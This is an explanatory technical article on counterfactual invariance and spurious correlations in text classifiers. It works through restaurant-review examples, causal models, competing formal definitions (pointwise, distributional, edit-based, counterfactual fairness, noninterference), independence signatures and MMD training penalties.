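# Counterfactual Invariance and Irrelevant Context in Text Models

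## What does it mean for part of a text to be irrelevant to a prediction?

For most tasks a text model performs, some properties of the text should not affect the output. For example, a classifier that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative is faulty if its output changes when "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food", because the writer praises the meal in both versions. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and introduces the term "counterfactual invariance" for the property the classifier lacks. A model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute, here the cuisine, if it gives the same output on a text and on the text its author would have written had the attribute been different and everything the attribute does not affect stayed the same. Similarly, an unrelated paragraph placed before a question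 should not change a language model's answer.

### What the models output, and what accuracy can hide

A text classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list and reports the most likely one. If it gives a review 0.9 positive and 0.1 negative, an edit might lower the positive probability to 0.6 without changing the reported label. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating. It can serve as a classifier if a user asks for a one-word verdict. But it usually produces free text, where it is less clear what counts as "the same output", since two replies can differ in wording and agree in substance.

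The cuisine fault has occurred in practice. In 2017 Robyn Speer built a sentiment classifier from standard parts for a ConceptNet tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. The classifier learned from lists of positive and negative words and classified 95% of held-out words correctly. Speer then scored sentences by averaging the scores of their words, with positive numbers meaning positive sentiment. "Let's go get Italian food" scored 2.04, the same sentence with "Chinese" 1.41, and with "Mexican" 0.39, although none of them expresses an opinion about food. A follow-up post, ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), tested the sentences on Perspective API, a deployed tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The Italian version got 9% and the Mexican one 29%. Language Log's *Annals of AI bias* (2023) still found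 large gaps between cuisines in a sentiment model that users had downloaded 3.7 million times in the previous month.

Speer's 95% did not reveal the problem because held-out test examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, so a regularity that helps in training also helps in the test. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* by inserting actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman in positive training reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. A classifier trained in the ordinary way then got 75.9% of unmodified test reviews right. Its accuracy rose to 87.0% when an inserted name agreed with the review's label and fell to 57.4% when the name was misleading. A tester who saw only agreeing names would have overestimated the classifier.

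Average accuracy can hide the same kind of failure. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report a toxic-comment classifier with 92.6% accuracy overall, but only 59.0% on the worst of sixteen groups, defined by the comment's label and the social group it mentions.

### Spurious correlation, in a table of counts

Two variables are correlated, or dependent, when learning the value of one changes the probabilities of the other. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. The correlation may be a coincidence, or the variables may share a cause, called a confounder.

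Suppose the restaurant reviews come from two websites. Writers on the strict site rarely praise anything and mostly visit Mexican restaurants. Writers on the generous site praise nearly everything and mostly visit Indian ones. Here are invented counts for 200 reviews:

| | Mexican, positive | Mexican, negative | Indian, positive | Indian, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict site | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
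| Generous site | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| Both sites | 32 | 68 | 68 | 32 |

Across both sites, 32% of the Mexican reviews and 68% of the Indian reviews are positive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines two propositions as independent when the probability of both together equals the product of their separate probabilities. Half of these reviews are Mexican and half are positive, so if cuisine and verdict were independent, a quarter of the reviews, or 50, would be in the "Mexican, positive" column. There are 32, so cuisine and verdict are dependent.

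The dependence disappears within each site. On the strict site, 16 of 80 Mexican reviews and 4 of 20 Indian reviews are positive, which is 20% in both cases. On the generous site, both figures are 80%. Cuisine and verdict are therefore *conditionally independent* given the site, meaning that once you know where a review appeared, also knowing the cuisine doesn't help you predict the verdict.

A classifier that ignored the prose and used only the cuisine would get 136 of the 200 reviews right, or 68%. In a city where the strict writers visit Indian restaurants and the generous ones Mexican, in the same proportions, it would get only 32% right, even though no English word had changed its meaning. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, works through the same situation with pizza and sushi. In that toy model, the matching pairs (pizza with praise, sushi with complaint) each have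 probability (1 + α)/4 and the mismatched pairs (1 − α)/4, so α sets the strength of the correlation. The counts above correspond to α = 0.36. Eisenstein argues that α can easily change sign between collections of texts, whereas it is hard to imagine reviewers using "amazing" as a complaint.

Spurious correlations can also arise from selection, the way someone picks the data. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a training set of restaurant reviews that includes only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that do not. The reviews themselves are unaltered, but every review in the set that mentions the ambiance is positive.

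A trained model does not necessarily use a correlation that is present in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava studied the task of deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. When the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", the odds of the label "contradiction" were about ten times as high, but neither of the two models they tested relied on this pattern. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reserves the word "shortcut" for a spurious correlation that a model does use.

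### Three questions about cause

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the graph for the invented reviews, arrows run from the site (U) to the cuisine (Z) and the writer's verdict (Y), and from Z and Y to the text (X). There is no arrow from cuisine to verdict. In other tasks the text comes before the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful.

A structural causal model turns the graph into equations. In the form that Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, use, each variable is a function of its direct causes and of a noise term N, which stands for everything the model leaves out:

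- U = N_U
- Z = f_Z(U, N_Z)
- Y = f_Y(U, N_Y)
- X = f_X(Z, Y, N_X)

Here N_Y might represent the state of the kitchen that evening, and N_X the writer's habits of phrasing. *Intervening* on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting Z to "Mexican" means sending every writer to a Mexican restaurant, which is different from selecting the reviews by writers who happened to go to one.

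In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. For the reviews, the kind of answer differs at each level.

*Association: what tends to occur together?* Among Mexican reviews, 32% are positive. Counting is enough to establish this.

If we intervened on the cuisine by sending every writer to a Mexican restaurant, the mix of sites would stay at half and half, and the share of positive reviews would be 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. Sending everyone to an Indian restaurant also gives 50%. The calculation needs the graph as well as the counts, because only the graph justifies averaging over sites this way.

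A counterfactual describes what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose a writer praised a Mexican meal, and we want to know whether the same writer would have praised an Indian meal that evening. We keep the noise terms at their original values, set Z to "Indian", and work through the equations again. The verdict stays positive because it does not depend on Z, but the text does, so "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". The new text is called the counterfactual text and written X(Indian). It may differ from the original by more than one word, since a review full of tacos would presumably become a review full of dosas. A program that swaps only the two adjectives therefore produces an approximation of the counterfactual text.

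Answers at one level do not settle questions at the next level up. In Pearl's example of a drug trial, nobody can re-run the experiment on the patients who took the drug to see how they would have fared without it. Similarly, suppose an editor assigned restaurants to critics by coin toss and found 50% praise for each cuisine. If the critics had been assigned the other cuisine, they might all have given the same verdict, or they might all have given the opposite one. Fawkes and Evans show with two yes-or-no variables that both possibilities, and everything in between, can fit identical data.

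Ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce labels on examples, is at the level of association, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) also places it there. Nothing in such training discourages a model from using a correlation that lowers its error. The requirement on the restaurant classifier is counterfactual: a given review should have received the same output if the cuisine had been different but the writer's verdict had been the same. Comparing average scores by cuisine does not show whether the classifier meets this requirement. A perfect classifier that responded only to each writer's verdict would still mark 32% of the Mexican reviews and 68% of the Indian ones positive, because those are the true shares.

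### Who decides what is irrelevant

Someone has to decide whether the cuisine ought to matter by deciding what the task is, because the equations don't establish this. The cuisine is irrelevant to judging whether this writer liked this meal, but it may be good evidence for a restaurant owner who wants to forecast next year's ratings. Language Log makes the same distinction when it objects that sentiment analysis should report the feeling a writer meant to convey, not popular opinion about the subject. Veitch and colleagues accordingly call spuriousness a "problem-specific judgement", and *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes the attribute in an invariance test as one that an analyst "believes should be causally irrelevant" to the label.

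People can dispute a judgement of irrelevance, and researchers disagree on the grounds for it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 (4%) defined spuriousness causally. In the rest, the usual objections to a correlation were that it fails on new data (44%), has no bearing on the task (36%), does social harm (28%) or is not something a human would use (18%), and some papers gave several reasons. These reasons can lead to different decisions about the same correlation. If Mexican restaurants got worse reviews on every site in the country, the correlation would hold up well on new data. A developer who cared only about that would keep it, but one who worried about unfairness to the restaurants would not.

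Some features that researchers call spurious do affect the correct answer. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that most spurious features in language tasks are of this kind, and that invariance is the wrong goal for them. For example, a classifier may rely too heavily on "not" as a sign of complaint, but "the food was not tasty" is a complaint and "the food was tasty" is not, so a classifier that ignored "not" would get one of them wrong. A lack of correlation does not prove irrelevance either. Eisenstein constructs a case where half the positive reviews and half the negative ones contain a negation, and neither the negation nor the adjective alone is correlated with the verdict. Changing either one still reverses the meaning. Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task, and the example strongly supports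 this.

### Proof, measurement and training

Once the attribute is fixed, the statement "this classifier ignores the cuisine" can rest on quite different kinds of support.

A *proof* covers every input in a stated set. Suppose a program replaces each of forty listed cuisine names with the same placeholder before the classifier receives the review. Any two reviews that differ only in those names become identical, so the classifier must give them the same output. The guarantee doesn't cover words outside the list, such as "tacos". The replacement can also remove relevant information, since "I ordered Indian food and they brought Mexican" would no longer show that the restaurant brought the wrong food. Other proofs assume a causal model. Fawkes and Evans restate an earlier result that a variable is counterfactually invariant to an attribute if the attribute has no causal path to it. A prediction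 computed only from parts of the text that the cuisine does not affect is therefore invariant to cuisine, provided that the causal graph is correct.

A *measurement* covers the inputs someone tried. A tester might draw 1,000 reviews at random, swap the cuisine in each and count how many predicted labels change. If none do, the true rate for that swap on that population of reviews is probably below 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. The rate could still be above zero, and the result does not extend to other swaps or other kinds of writing.

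A *training method* aims at invariance without ensuring it. Grunenwald and colleagues retrained their film-review classifier with invariant risk minimization, which uses several training sets in which the suspect correlation has different strengths. They used two sets, one in which the actor's name always agreed with the label and one in which it agreed 85% of the time. The technique adds a penalty whenever rescaling the model's output would reduce its error on any single set, which discourages reliance on a cue that predicts the label better in some sets than in others. The gap between the best and worst test conditions shrank from 29.6 percentage points to 5.5, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The 5.5-point gap was measured with two actors' names, and the training procedure does not limit how large it could be for other names.

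## How is counterfactual invariance defined?

Counterfactual invariance has several formal definitions, and a model can satisfy one while failing another on every input. A definition may compare two outputs for one writer, two distributions of outputs over many writers, or the outputs on a text and on an edited copy of it.

### The pointwise definition

Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z if

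f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) almost everywhere, for all z and z'.

Here f is a function that takes a text and returns an output, and z and z' are any two values of the attribute, such as "Mexican" and "Indian". X(z) is the counterfactual text, which equals f_X(z, Y, N_X) in the equations for the restaurant reviews. If the writer actually ate Mexican food, X(Mexican) is the review on the website, and nobody sees X(Indian). Veitch and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can check the definition directly on observed data.

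"Almost everywhere" allows exceptions as long as their total probability is zero. Texts are finite strings, so there are only countably many pairs of them, and the only exceptions allowed are pairs that each have probability zero, which in practice never occur. A predictor is therefore not invariant if changing the cuisine would change its output for even one rare kind of writer.

The output of f can be a label or a probability, and a classifier may be invariant in its labels without being invariant in its probabilities.

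The definition doesn't require accuracy, so a classifier that calls every review positive satisfies it. It also allows a predictor to use parts of the text that the attribute affects, provided the effect disappears before the output. In an example by Fawkes and Evans, changing the attribute adds 2 to a number, and the outcome depends only on whether the number is odd or even. They prove that when all variables are discrete, almost no causal model permits such cancellations.

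### Counterfactual fairness

The pointwise definition has a predecessor in research on automated decisions about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, considered predictors used in lending, insurance and policing, where Z is a protected attribute such as race and X stands for the other observed facts about a person. Write Ŷ(z) for the output the person would have received had the attribute been z. The predictor is counterfactually fair if

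P(Ŷ(z) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Ŷ(z') = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every output y, every alternative value z', and every combination of facts x and z. The vertical bar means "given". Both sides concern a person who actually has attribute z and facts x. The left side gives the probability of output y with the attribute as it is, and the right side gives the probability of y had the attribute been z'.

The first step in computing the right side is *abduction*, which means inferring the person's unobserved background factors from the observed facts. The next steps are to change Z and solve the equations again, as for a counterfactual text. Abduction usually gives probabilities rather than one answer, because different background factors can lead to the same facts. For example, many writers could have written the short review "The food was fine", and they would have described an Indian meal in different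 words.

Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with a car insurer, and Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, give a version of the example with numbers. Gender is 0 or 1 and a driver's aggressiveness lies between 0 and 1. The equations are:

- engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness
- accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness

The insurer wants to surcharge drivers whose risk exceeds 12, but it cannot observe aggressiveness. One classifier uses engine power alone and surcharges drivers whose engine power is above about 5.6. A driver with gender 1 and aggressiveness 0.5 has an engine power of 7 and pays the surcharge. With gender 0, the same driver would have had an engine power of 4 and paid the normal price. Teuber and Beckert calculate that changing gender would alter this classifier's decision for 36% of drivers. Another classifier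 uses both gender and engine power. It subtracts about 3 from the engine power of drivers with gender 1, which leaves roughly 8 × aggressiveness for everyone, and Teuber and Beckert find it counterfactually fair. In this example, hiding gender from the classifier causes the unfairness, because engine power still carries information about gender and the classifier can no longer correct for it.

One cannot test the definition by matching similar people. Using the same numbers, suppose two drivers both have engine power 7, one with gender 1 and aggressiveness 0.5, the other with gender 0 and aggressiveness 0.875. The fair classifier surcharges only the more aggressive driver. A tester who compared drivers with equal engines would see a difference between the genders, although neither driver's decision depends on gender. Kusner and colleagues make the general point that comparing individuals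 who share the same observed facts is not a counterfactual comparison. Likewise, comparing one writer's review of a Mexican meal with someone else's similar review of an Indian meal does not show what the classifier would have done with the first writer's review of an Indian meal.

### Comparing distributions, and the exclusive-or example

Quinzan, Casolo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Counterfactually Invariant Predictors*, regard comparisons for a single individual as too fine-grained for their purposes. They choose a set of observed variables W and compare all the cases that share the same values w. An outcome Y is invariant in their sense if

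P(Y(z) = y | W = w) = P(Y(z') = y | W = w)

for all z and z' and, up to exceptions of probability zero, all w. Y can be a predictor's output. The strength of this condition depends on W. If W contains no variables at all, the condition only requires that the overall mix of outputs be the same whether everyone has the attribute value z or everyone has z'.

Kusner and colleagues had already objected to criteria that average effects across people, because a rule could discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half, and the two effects would cancel.

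Fawkes and Evans give an example in which the cancellation is perfect. Let Z be 0 or 1 by the toss of a fair coin, and let a separate fair coin determine a noise term N. The outcome Y is the exclusive-or of the two: it equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Only two cases are possible for any individual, each with probability one half:

| Noise N | Outcome if Z = 0 | Outcome if Z = 1 |
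|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each outcome column contains one 0 and one 1, so the outcome is 1 with probability one half under either value of Z, and the distributional condition holds with W empty. It also holds if W contains Z, because the second coin is independent of the first. But the two outcomes in each row differ, so the probability that Y(0) equals Y(1) is zero, and the pointwise definition fails for every individual.

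Suppose half of all reviewers end their reviews with an exclamation mark, whatever they eat, and a classifier labels a Mexican review positive if it has the exclamation mark and an Indian review positive if it lacks one. If every reviewer went to a Mexican restaurant, half the reviews would be labeled positive, and the same would be true if they all went to an Indian restaurant. But each review would have received the opposite label if its writer had gone to the other kind of restaurant.

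In this example, the distributional condition fails if W includes the outcome. Among cases with Z = 0 and Y = 1, the noise must be 1, so Y would have been 0 had Z been 1. Changing Z from 0 to 1 therefore lowers the probability that Y = 1 from one to zero. Fawkes and Evans use a version of Quinzan's definition that also always conditions on the actual value of Z. They prove that pointwise invariance implies distributional invariance for every choice of W, but that the reverse is guaranteed only if W contains the outcome.

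For a predictor f without randomness, the output given the input text x is f(x) with probability one. If the counterfactual output has the same distribution given x, it must also equal f(x) with probability one, which is the pointwise condition. Fawkes and Evans conclude that Kusner's definition and Veitch's are equivalent for functions of the observed input. The exclamation-mark classifier therefore fails Kusner's test, since that test starts from each person's observed facts.

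The equivalence fails when the predictor is random. Kusner and colleagues consider a predictor that adds fresh noise each time it runs, and doubt that such noise is unfair. Its outputs in the actual and counterfactual cases may never match, even though their distributions are identical. A language model that picks tokens at random can give two different replies to the same prompt, so an exact match between single replies is a poor criterion. For open-ended answers, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the distribution over conclusions, recommendations, tone and similar features to be approximately the same for both prompts.

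The distributional definition also has a practical advantage. Quinzan and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions about the causal graph and its equations, a predictor satisfies this definition if a certain statistical independence holds, which can be tested with ordinary data. Fawkes and Evans prove that no such independence can establish the pointwise definition for a predictor whose output varies at all.

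### Replacing the counterfactual text with an edit

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, avoid the unobservable text altogether. They use an edit function Φ, which turns a text x into a set of altered texts Φ(x), and require

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ε for every text x and every x' in Φ(x).

The output f(x) is a number, such as the probability that a comment is toxic, and ε is the largest difference the tester will accept. One toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. If Φ swaps "gay" and "straight", the outputs differ by 0.96, so the model fails for any ε below 0.96.

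Checking the condition on one text requires no causal model and no knowledge of the writer. A tester runs the edit function, runs the classifier on the original and on each edited version, and subtracts. The cost is that the result depends on the edits. Suppose Φ exchanges the words "Mexican" and "Indian" and does nothing else:

- "The tacos were tasty" contains neither word, so Φ produces no edited text. The condition holds automatically, even if the classifier treats "tacos" as a complaint.
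- "Tasty Mexican tacos" becomes "tasty Indian tacos", which few reviewers would ever write. A classifier might give this odd phrase a low score and still treat every realistic pair of counterfactual texts alike.

Passing the edit test is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual invariance. Passing would imply pointwise invariance if ε were zero and Φ(x) contained every text that could be a counterfactual version of x. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their word swaps do not produce every such text, since turning "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple" takes more than one substitution. They also allow a tester to leave out asymmetric counterfactuals, the pairs of texts for which the correct outputs differ. Such decisions about identity terms are part of the specification because they determine which differences count as faults.

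Two versions of a text can score within the tolerance ε of each other and still be treated differently. With ε = 0.05, a comment may score 0.48 and its edited version 0.52, so a website that removes comments scoring above 0.5 would remove only the edited version. In their experiments, Garg and colleagues report the gap averaged over each text's edited versions and then over a dataset. The definition is stricter, because a single gap above ε violates it, however small the average is.

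### Why one run can never violate invariance

One wrong label proves that a classifier makes mistakes, but a classifier's output on a single text cannot prove that it is not invariant. A constant classifier that gives this output to every text is invariant, and it would produce the same output on this text.

Two runs can be enough to show that a classifier violates counterfactual invariance. If it labels "tasty Mexican food" positive and "tasty Indian food" negative, it violates the edit-based definition for the edit that swaps "Mexican" and "Indian". The same outputs violate the pointwise definition only if one text is a counterfactual version of the other.

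An older requirement in computer security, Goguen and Meseguer's confidentiality condition noninterference, has the same structure. It requires that the commands of users with high security clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. One cannot check this from the log of a single session, because one would also have to know what the low-clearance users would have seen without those commands. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call a condition a "hyperproperty" if it applies to the whole set of a system's possible runs rather than to each run by itself. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, classifies robustness as a hyperproperty too.

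A hyperproperty is a 2-safety property if every violation shows up in at most two finite runs. Edit-based invariance is a 2-safety property when the classifier is deterministic. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) points out that the input to a deterministic network determines the entire run, so a pair of runs amounts to a pair of inputs. Clarkson and Schneider prove that placing two copies of a system side by side converts any 2-safety property into an ordinary property of single runs. For a classifier, the combined program takes both x and x', classifies each, and reports whether the outputs agree. Invariance then means that the program reports agreement on every allowed pair.

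The distributional definition does not have this form. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a comparable case, a limit on a system's mean response time over all its runs. No finite collection of slow responses violates the limit, because enough fast ones could bring the mean back down. Similarly, two differing outputs don't refute distributional invariance, since other cases may balance them, as they always do in the exclusive-or example.

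Teuber and Beckert apply noninterference to fairness by treating the protected attribute as the secret. If a program P takes a group g and another input u, they require P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for all groups g₁ and g₂ and every u. One of their example programs approves an applicant exactly when g and u are both 1 or both 2. If u is equally likely to be 1 or 2 in each group, both groups have a 50% approval rate, but changing g reverses every decision. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, and comparing approval rates would not detect it.

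Analysts can sometimes prove that a program meets the condition, because the condition concerns the program's code. The German government publishes a Java program of about 1,500 lines that calculates wage tax. The program takes each employee's religious affiliation as an input because it also calculates church tax, and an error could let the affiliation influence the wage tax. Analysts can't test every combination of inputs, since 21 of the 35 inputs can be arbitrary integers. Teuber and Beckert ran an automatic information-flow analysis on the versions for 2015 to 2023 and established that religion has no influence on the wage tax. The program is therefore invariant to religion in its wage tax output, even though it uses religion to calculate church tax.

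Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding noninterference and deciding counterfactual fairness are both co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Given a violating pair of inputs, anyone can quickly confirm the violation, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every such network, that no violating pair exists.

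An analyst can change religion in the tax program and leave the other 34 inputs alone, but a restaurant review has no separate input for the cuisine. Teuber and Beckert deal with dependent inputs by attaching the causal model to the front of the decision program. The combined program takes the attribute and the background factors, generates the facts that the predictor receives, and returns the decision. They prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when the combined program satisfies noninterference. For reviews, the combined program would have to generate the text each writer would have written about each cuisine. Nobody has the exact equations for that, so testers of text models usually use an edit function to produce the second text of the pair.

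The definitions therefore differ in the information a tester needs:

| Definition | What one compares | What one must know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise (Veitch and colleagues) | The outputs on X(z) and X(z') for the same writer and occasion | Both counterfactual texts, or the equations and noise terms that generate them |
| Counterfactual fairness (Kusner and colleagues) | The output distributions under the actual and an alternative attribute, given one person's observed facts | The causal model, including the probabilities of the background factors given those facts |
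| Distributional (Quinzan and colleagues) | The output distributions under z and z' among cases with the same W | The counterfactual distributions given W, which a causal graph and observational data supply only under strong assumptions |
| Distributional, with W empty | The output distributions if everyone had z and if everyone had z' | The results of a randomized experiment, or a causal graph and suitable observational data |
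| Edit-based (Garg and colleagues) | The outputs on x and on each edited text in Φ(x) | The edit function, the tolerance ε and the model's outputs |
| Noninterference (Teuber and Beckert) | A program's outputs on inputs that differ only in the protected attribute | The program, with the attribute as a separate input |

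## Why does it matter whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text?

An edit function is one substitute for counterfactual texts, and a statistical test on ordinary data is another. The test is possible because the output of a counterfactually invariant classifier usually has to be independent of the attribute, either across all texts or only among texts with the same label, depending mainly on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Training a classifier to satisfy the wrong kind of independence can make it less accurate and even more sensitive to the attribute.

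### The two graphs

Veitch and colleagues work with two causal graphs. In one, the text causes the label. For example, shoppers read a product review (X) and vote on whether it helped them (Y). The attribute Z is the review's sentiment. A developer predicting helpfulness may want the prediction to stay the same when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!".

In the other graph, the label causes the text. For example, a reviewer decides on a star rating for a film (Y), then writes a review to explain it (X). Z is the film's genre. Replacing "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, should not change the predicted rating. The restaurant reviews also fit this graph, since the writer reaches a verdict before writing. The same review can fit either graph, depending on which label someone wants to predict.

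In both graphs, the attribute and the label may be correlated for reasons that have nothing to do with the text. One reason is confounding, for example by product type. Book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, and book buyers may also be more likely to vote a review helpful. The other is selection, where a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on both the attribute and the label. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Genre and rating will be correlated in the dataset even if they are independent among all films.

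### Three parts of a text

Writing out every cause and effect in a review would be hopeless, since topic, tone and quality of writing all play a role. Veitch and colleagues instead divide the text into three parts according to how each is related to Z and Y:

| Part of the text | Text causes label (Z is sentiment, Y is helpfulness) | Label causes text (Z is genre, Y is star rating) |
|---|---|---|
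| Attribute-free | Sentiment does not affect it, but it may affect the votes, such as a note on sizing | Genre does not affect it, but the rating may, such as "I loved it" |
| Label-free | Sentiment affects it, but it does not affect the votes, such as a cheerful greeting | Genre affects it, but the rating does not, such as a mention of the film's spaceship |
| Shared | Sentiment affects it and it affects the votes, such as the extra detail an enthusiastic reviewer adds | Genre and rating both affect it, such as "Sandler", if he appears in good comedies and in bad films of other genres |

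They prove that, for an attribute Z with discrete values, a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends only on the attribute-free part of the text. Deriving a testable consequence requires knowing only how this part is connected to Z in the graph, not finding it in an actual review.

Ordinary training also rewards a classifier for using the label-free part, because the spaceship reveals the genre, and the genre predicts the rating in the training data.

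### Which independence each graph implies

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Veitch and colleagues prove that a counterfactually invariant predictor f satisfies the following independence signatures:

- If the label causes the text, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. This holds under both confounding and selection.
- If the text causes the label, and Y and Z may be confounded but there is no selection, f(X) ⊥ Z.
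- If the text causes the label, and there may be selection but no confounding, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that the association is "purely spurious". This means that someone who knew Z and the attribute-free part could learn nothing more about Y from the rest of the text.

The proof covers each path between the attribute-free part and Z in the graph. A path through a common cause or an intermediate variable in a causal chain carries dependence, and conditioning on that variable blocks it. When two arrows on a path point into the same variable, called a collider, the path carries no dependence unless we condition on the collider.

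When the label causes the text, every path from the attribute-free part of the text to Z first goes back to the label Y. In the restaurant example, the path runs from the prose to the verdict, then to the website, then to the cuisine. Conditioning on the verdict blocks this path. Otherwise the path stays open, and even an ideal classifier's outputs are correlated with the cuisine.

When the text causes the label, the arrows point into Y. Here Y is the helpfulness votes, which depend on both the attribute-free part of the text and the type of product, and the type of product also influences sentiment. The votes are therefore a collider, so the path between the attribute-free part and sentiment is blocked unless we condition on them. Suppose readers vote a review helpful if it is detailed or if it is about a book. Half of all reviews are detailed and, independently, half are about books. Among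 the helpful reviews, all of those that lack detail are about books, compared with only half of the detailed ones. Because book reviewers are more upbeat, detail and sentiment are dependent among helpful reviews. A predictor that responds only to detail would therefore violate f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, even though it is invariant to sentiment.

Selection changes the result again because the dataset is already conditioned on a common effect of Y and Z. This opens the path from the attribute-free part of the text through Y to Z, and conditioning on Y closes it. But conditioning on Y would also open any path on which another arrow points into Y, either from a confounder or from the shared part of the text. This signature therefore requires no confounding and a purely spurious association.

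All three signatures also assume that the attribute-free part has no other connection with Z. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation. Suppose writers on the strict restaurant site also use shorter sentences. The cuisine does not affect sentence length, so an invariant classifier may use sentence length. But among positive reviews, those with short sentences are more likely to come from the strict site, and therefore to be about Mexican food. The signature does not hold for this classifier, and training that enforced it would discard useful information.

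### Demographic parity and equalized odds

When Z is a protected attribute such as race, the signatures match two standard criteria for fairness between groups. *Demographic parity* requires the same share of positive outputs in every group, written f(X) ⊥ Z. *Equalized odds* requires the same share in every group among people with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

A useful classifier usually cannot satisfy both. In the restaurant data, 32% of the Mexican reviews and 68% of the Indian ones are positive. Suppose a classifier satisfies equalized odds, and let h be the share of positive reviews that it marks positive and m the share of negative reviews that it marks positive. Demographic parity then requires

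0.32h + 0.68m = 0.68h + 0.32m,

which is true only if h = m. Such a classifier marks praise and complaint positive equally often, so its output carries no information about the verdict.

*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) matches three situations to three fairness criteria. Its example for demographic parity is predicting whether someone will commit another crime when race affects which crimes the police report but not who commits them. Equalized odds fits a medical dataset that includes only people who had lab work, if both disease and socioeconomic status make lab work more likely. Calibration requires that people with the same prediction have the same rate of positive labels in every group (Y ⊥ Z | f(X)). It fits loan records from a bank whose customers chose it partly because of their finances and partly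 because of their group.

In each situation, Anthis and Veitch go further than the earlier theorem and treat the group criterion as equivalent to counterfactual fairness. To do this, they assume that no causal effects cancel exactly, which excludes cases like the exclusive-or predictor. Without such an assumption, the signatures are necessary but not sufficient.

### From an independence to a training penalty

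Veitch and colleagues turn a signature into a training method by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × penalty.

The number λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is a *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. To compute it, one needs a kernel, which is a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two outputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical outputs and falls toward 0 as they move apart. If a and a' are independent random outputs from one group, and b and b' from the other, then

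MMD² = E[k(a, a')] + E[k(b, b')] − 2E[k(a, b)],

where E means the average. If the groups have the same distribution, outputs are as similar across groups as within them, and the terms cancel.

For a yes-or-no label and attribute, the two penalties are:

- marginal penalty = MMD between the outputs for Z = 0 and the outputs for Z = 1
- conditional penalty = the same distance computed among texts with Y = 0, plus the same distance among texts with Y = 1

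Suppose a classifier always identifies the writer's verdict in the 200 restaurant reviews, and let k be 1 if two predicted labels match and 0 if they differ. Two random Mexican reviews get the same label with probability 0.32² + 0.68² = 0.5648, as do two random Indian reviews. A Mexican and an Indian review get the same label with probability 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.4352. The marginal penalty, using the squared distance, is therefore 0.5648 + 0.5648 − 2 × 0.4352 ≈ 0.26. The conditional penalty is zero because all positive reviews get one label and all negative reviews get the other.

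The same calculation for three more classifiers gives:

| Classifier | Correct out of 200 | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always identifies the verdict | 200 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Marks Indian reviews positive and Mexican ones negative | 136 | 2 | 4 |
| Equalizes the cuisines by getting 18 Mexican complaints and 18 positive Indian reviews wrong | 164 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Marks every review positive | 100 | 0 | 0 |

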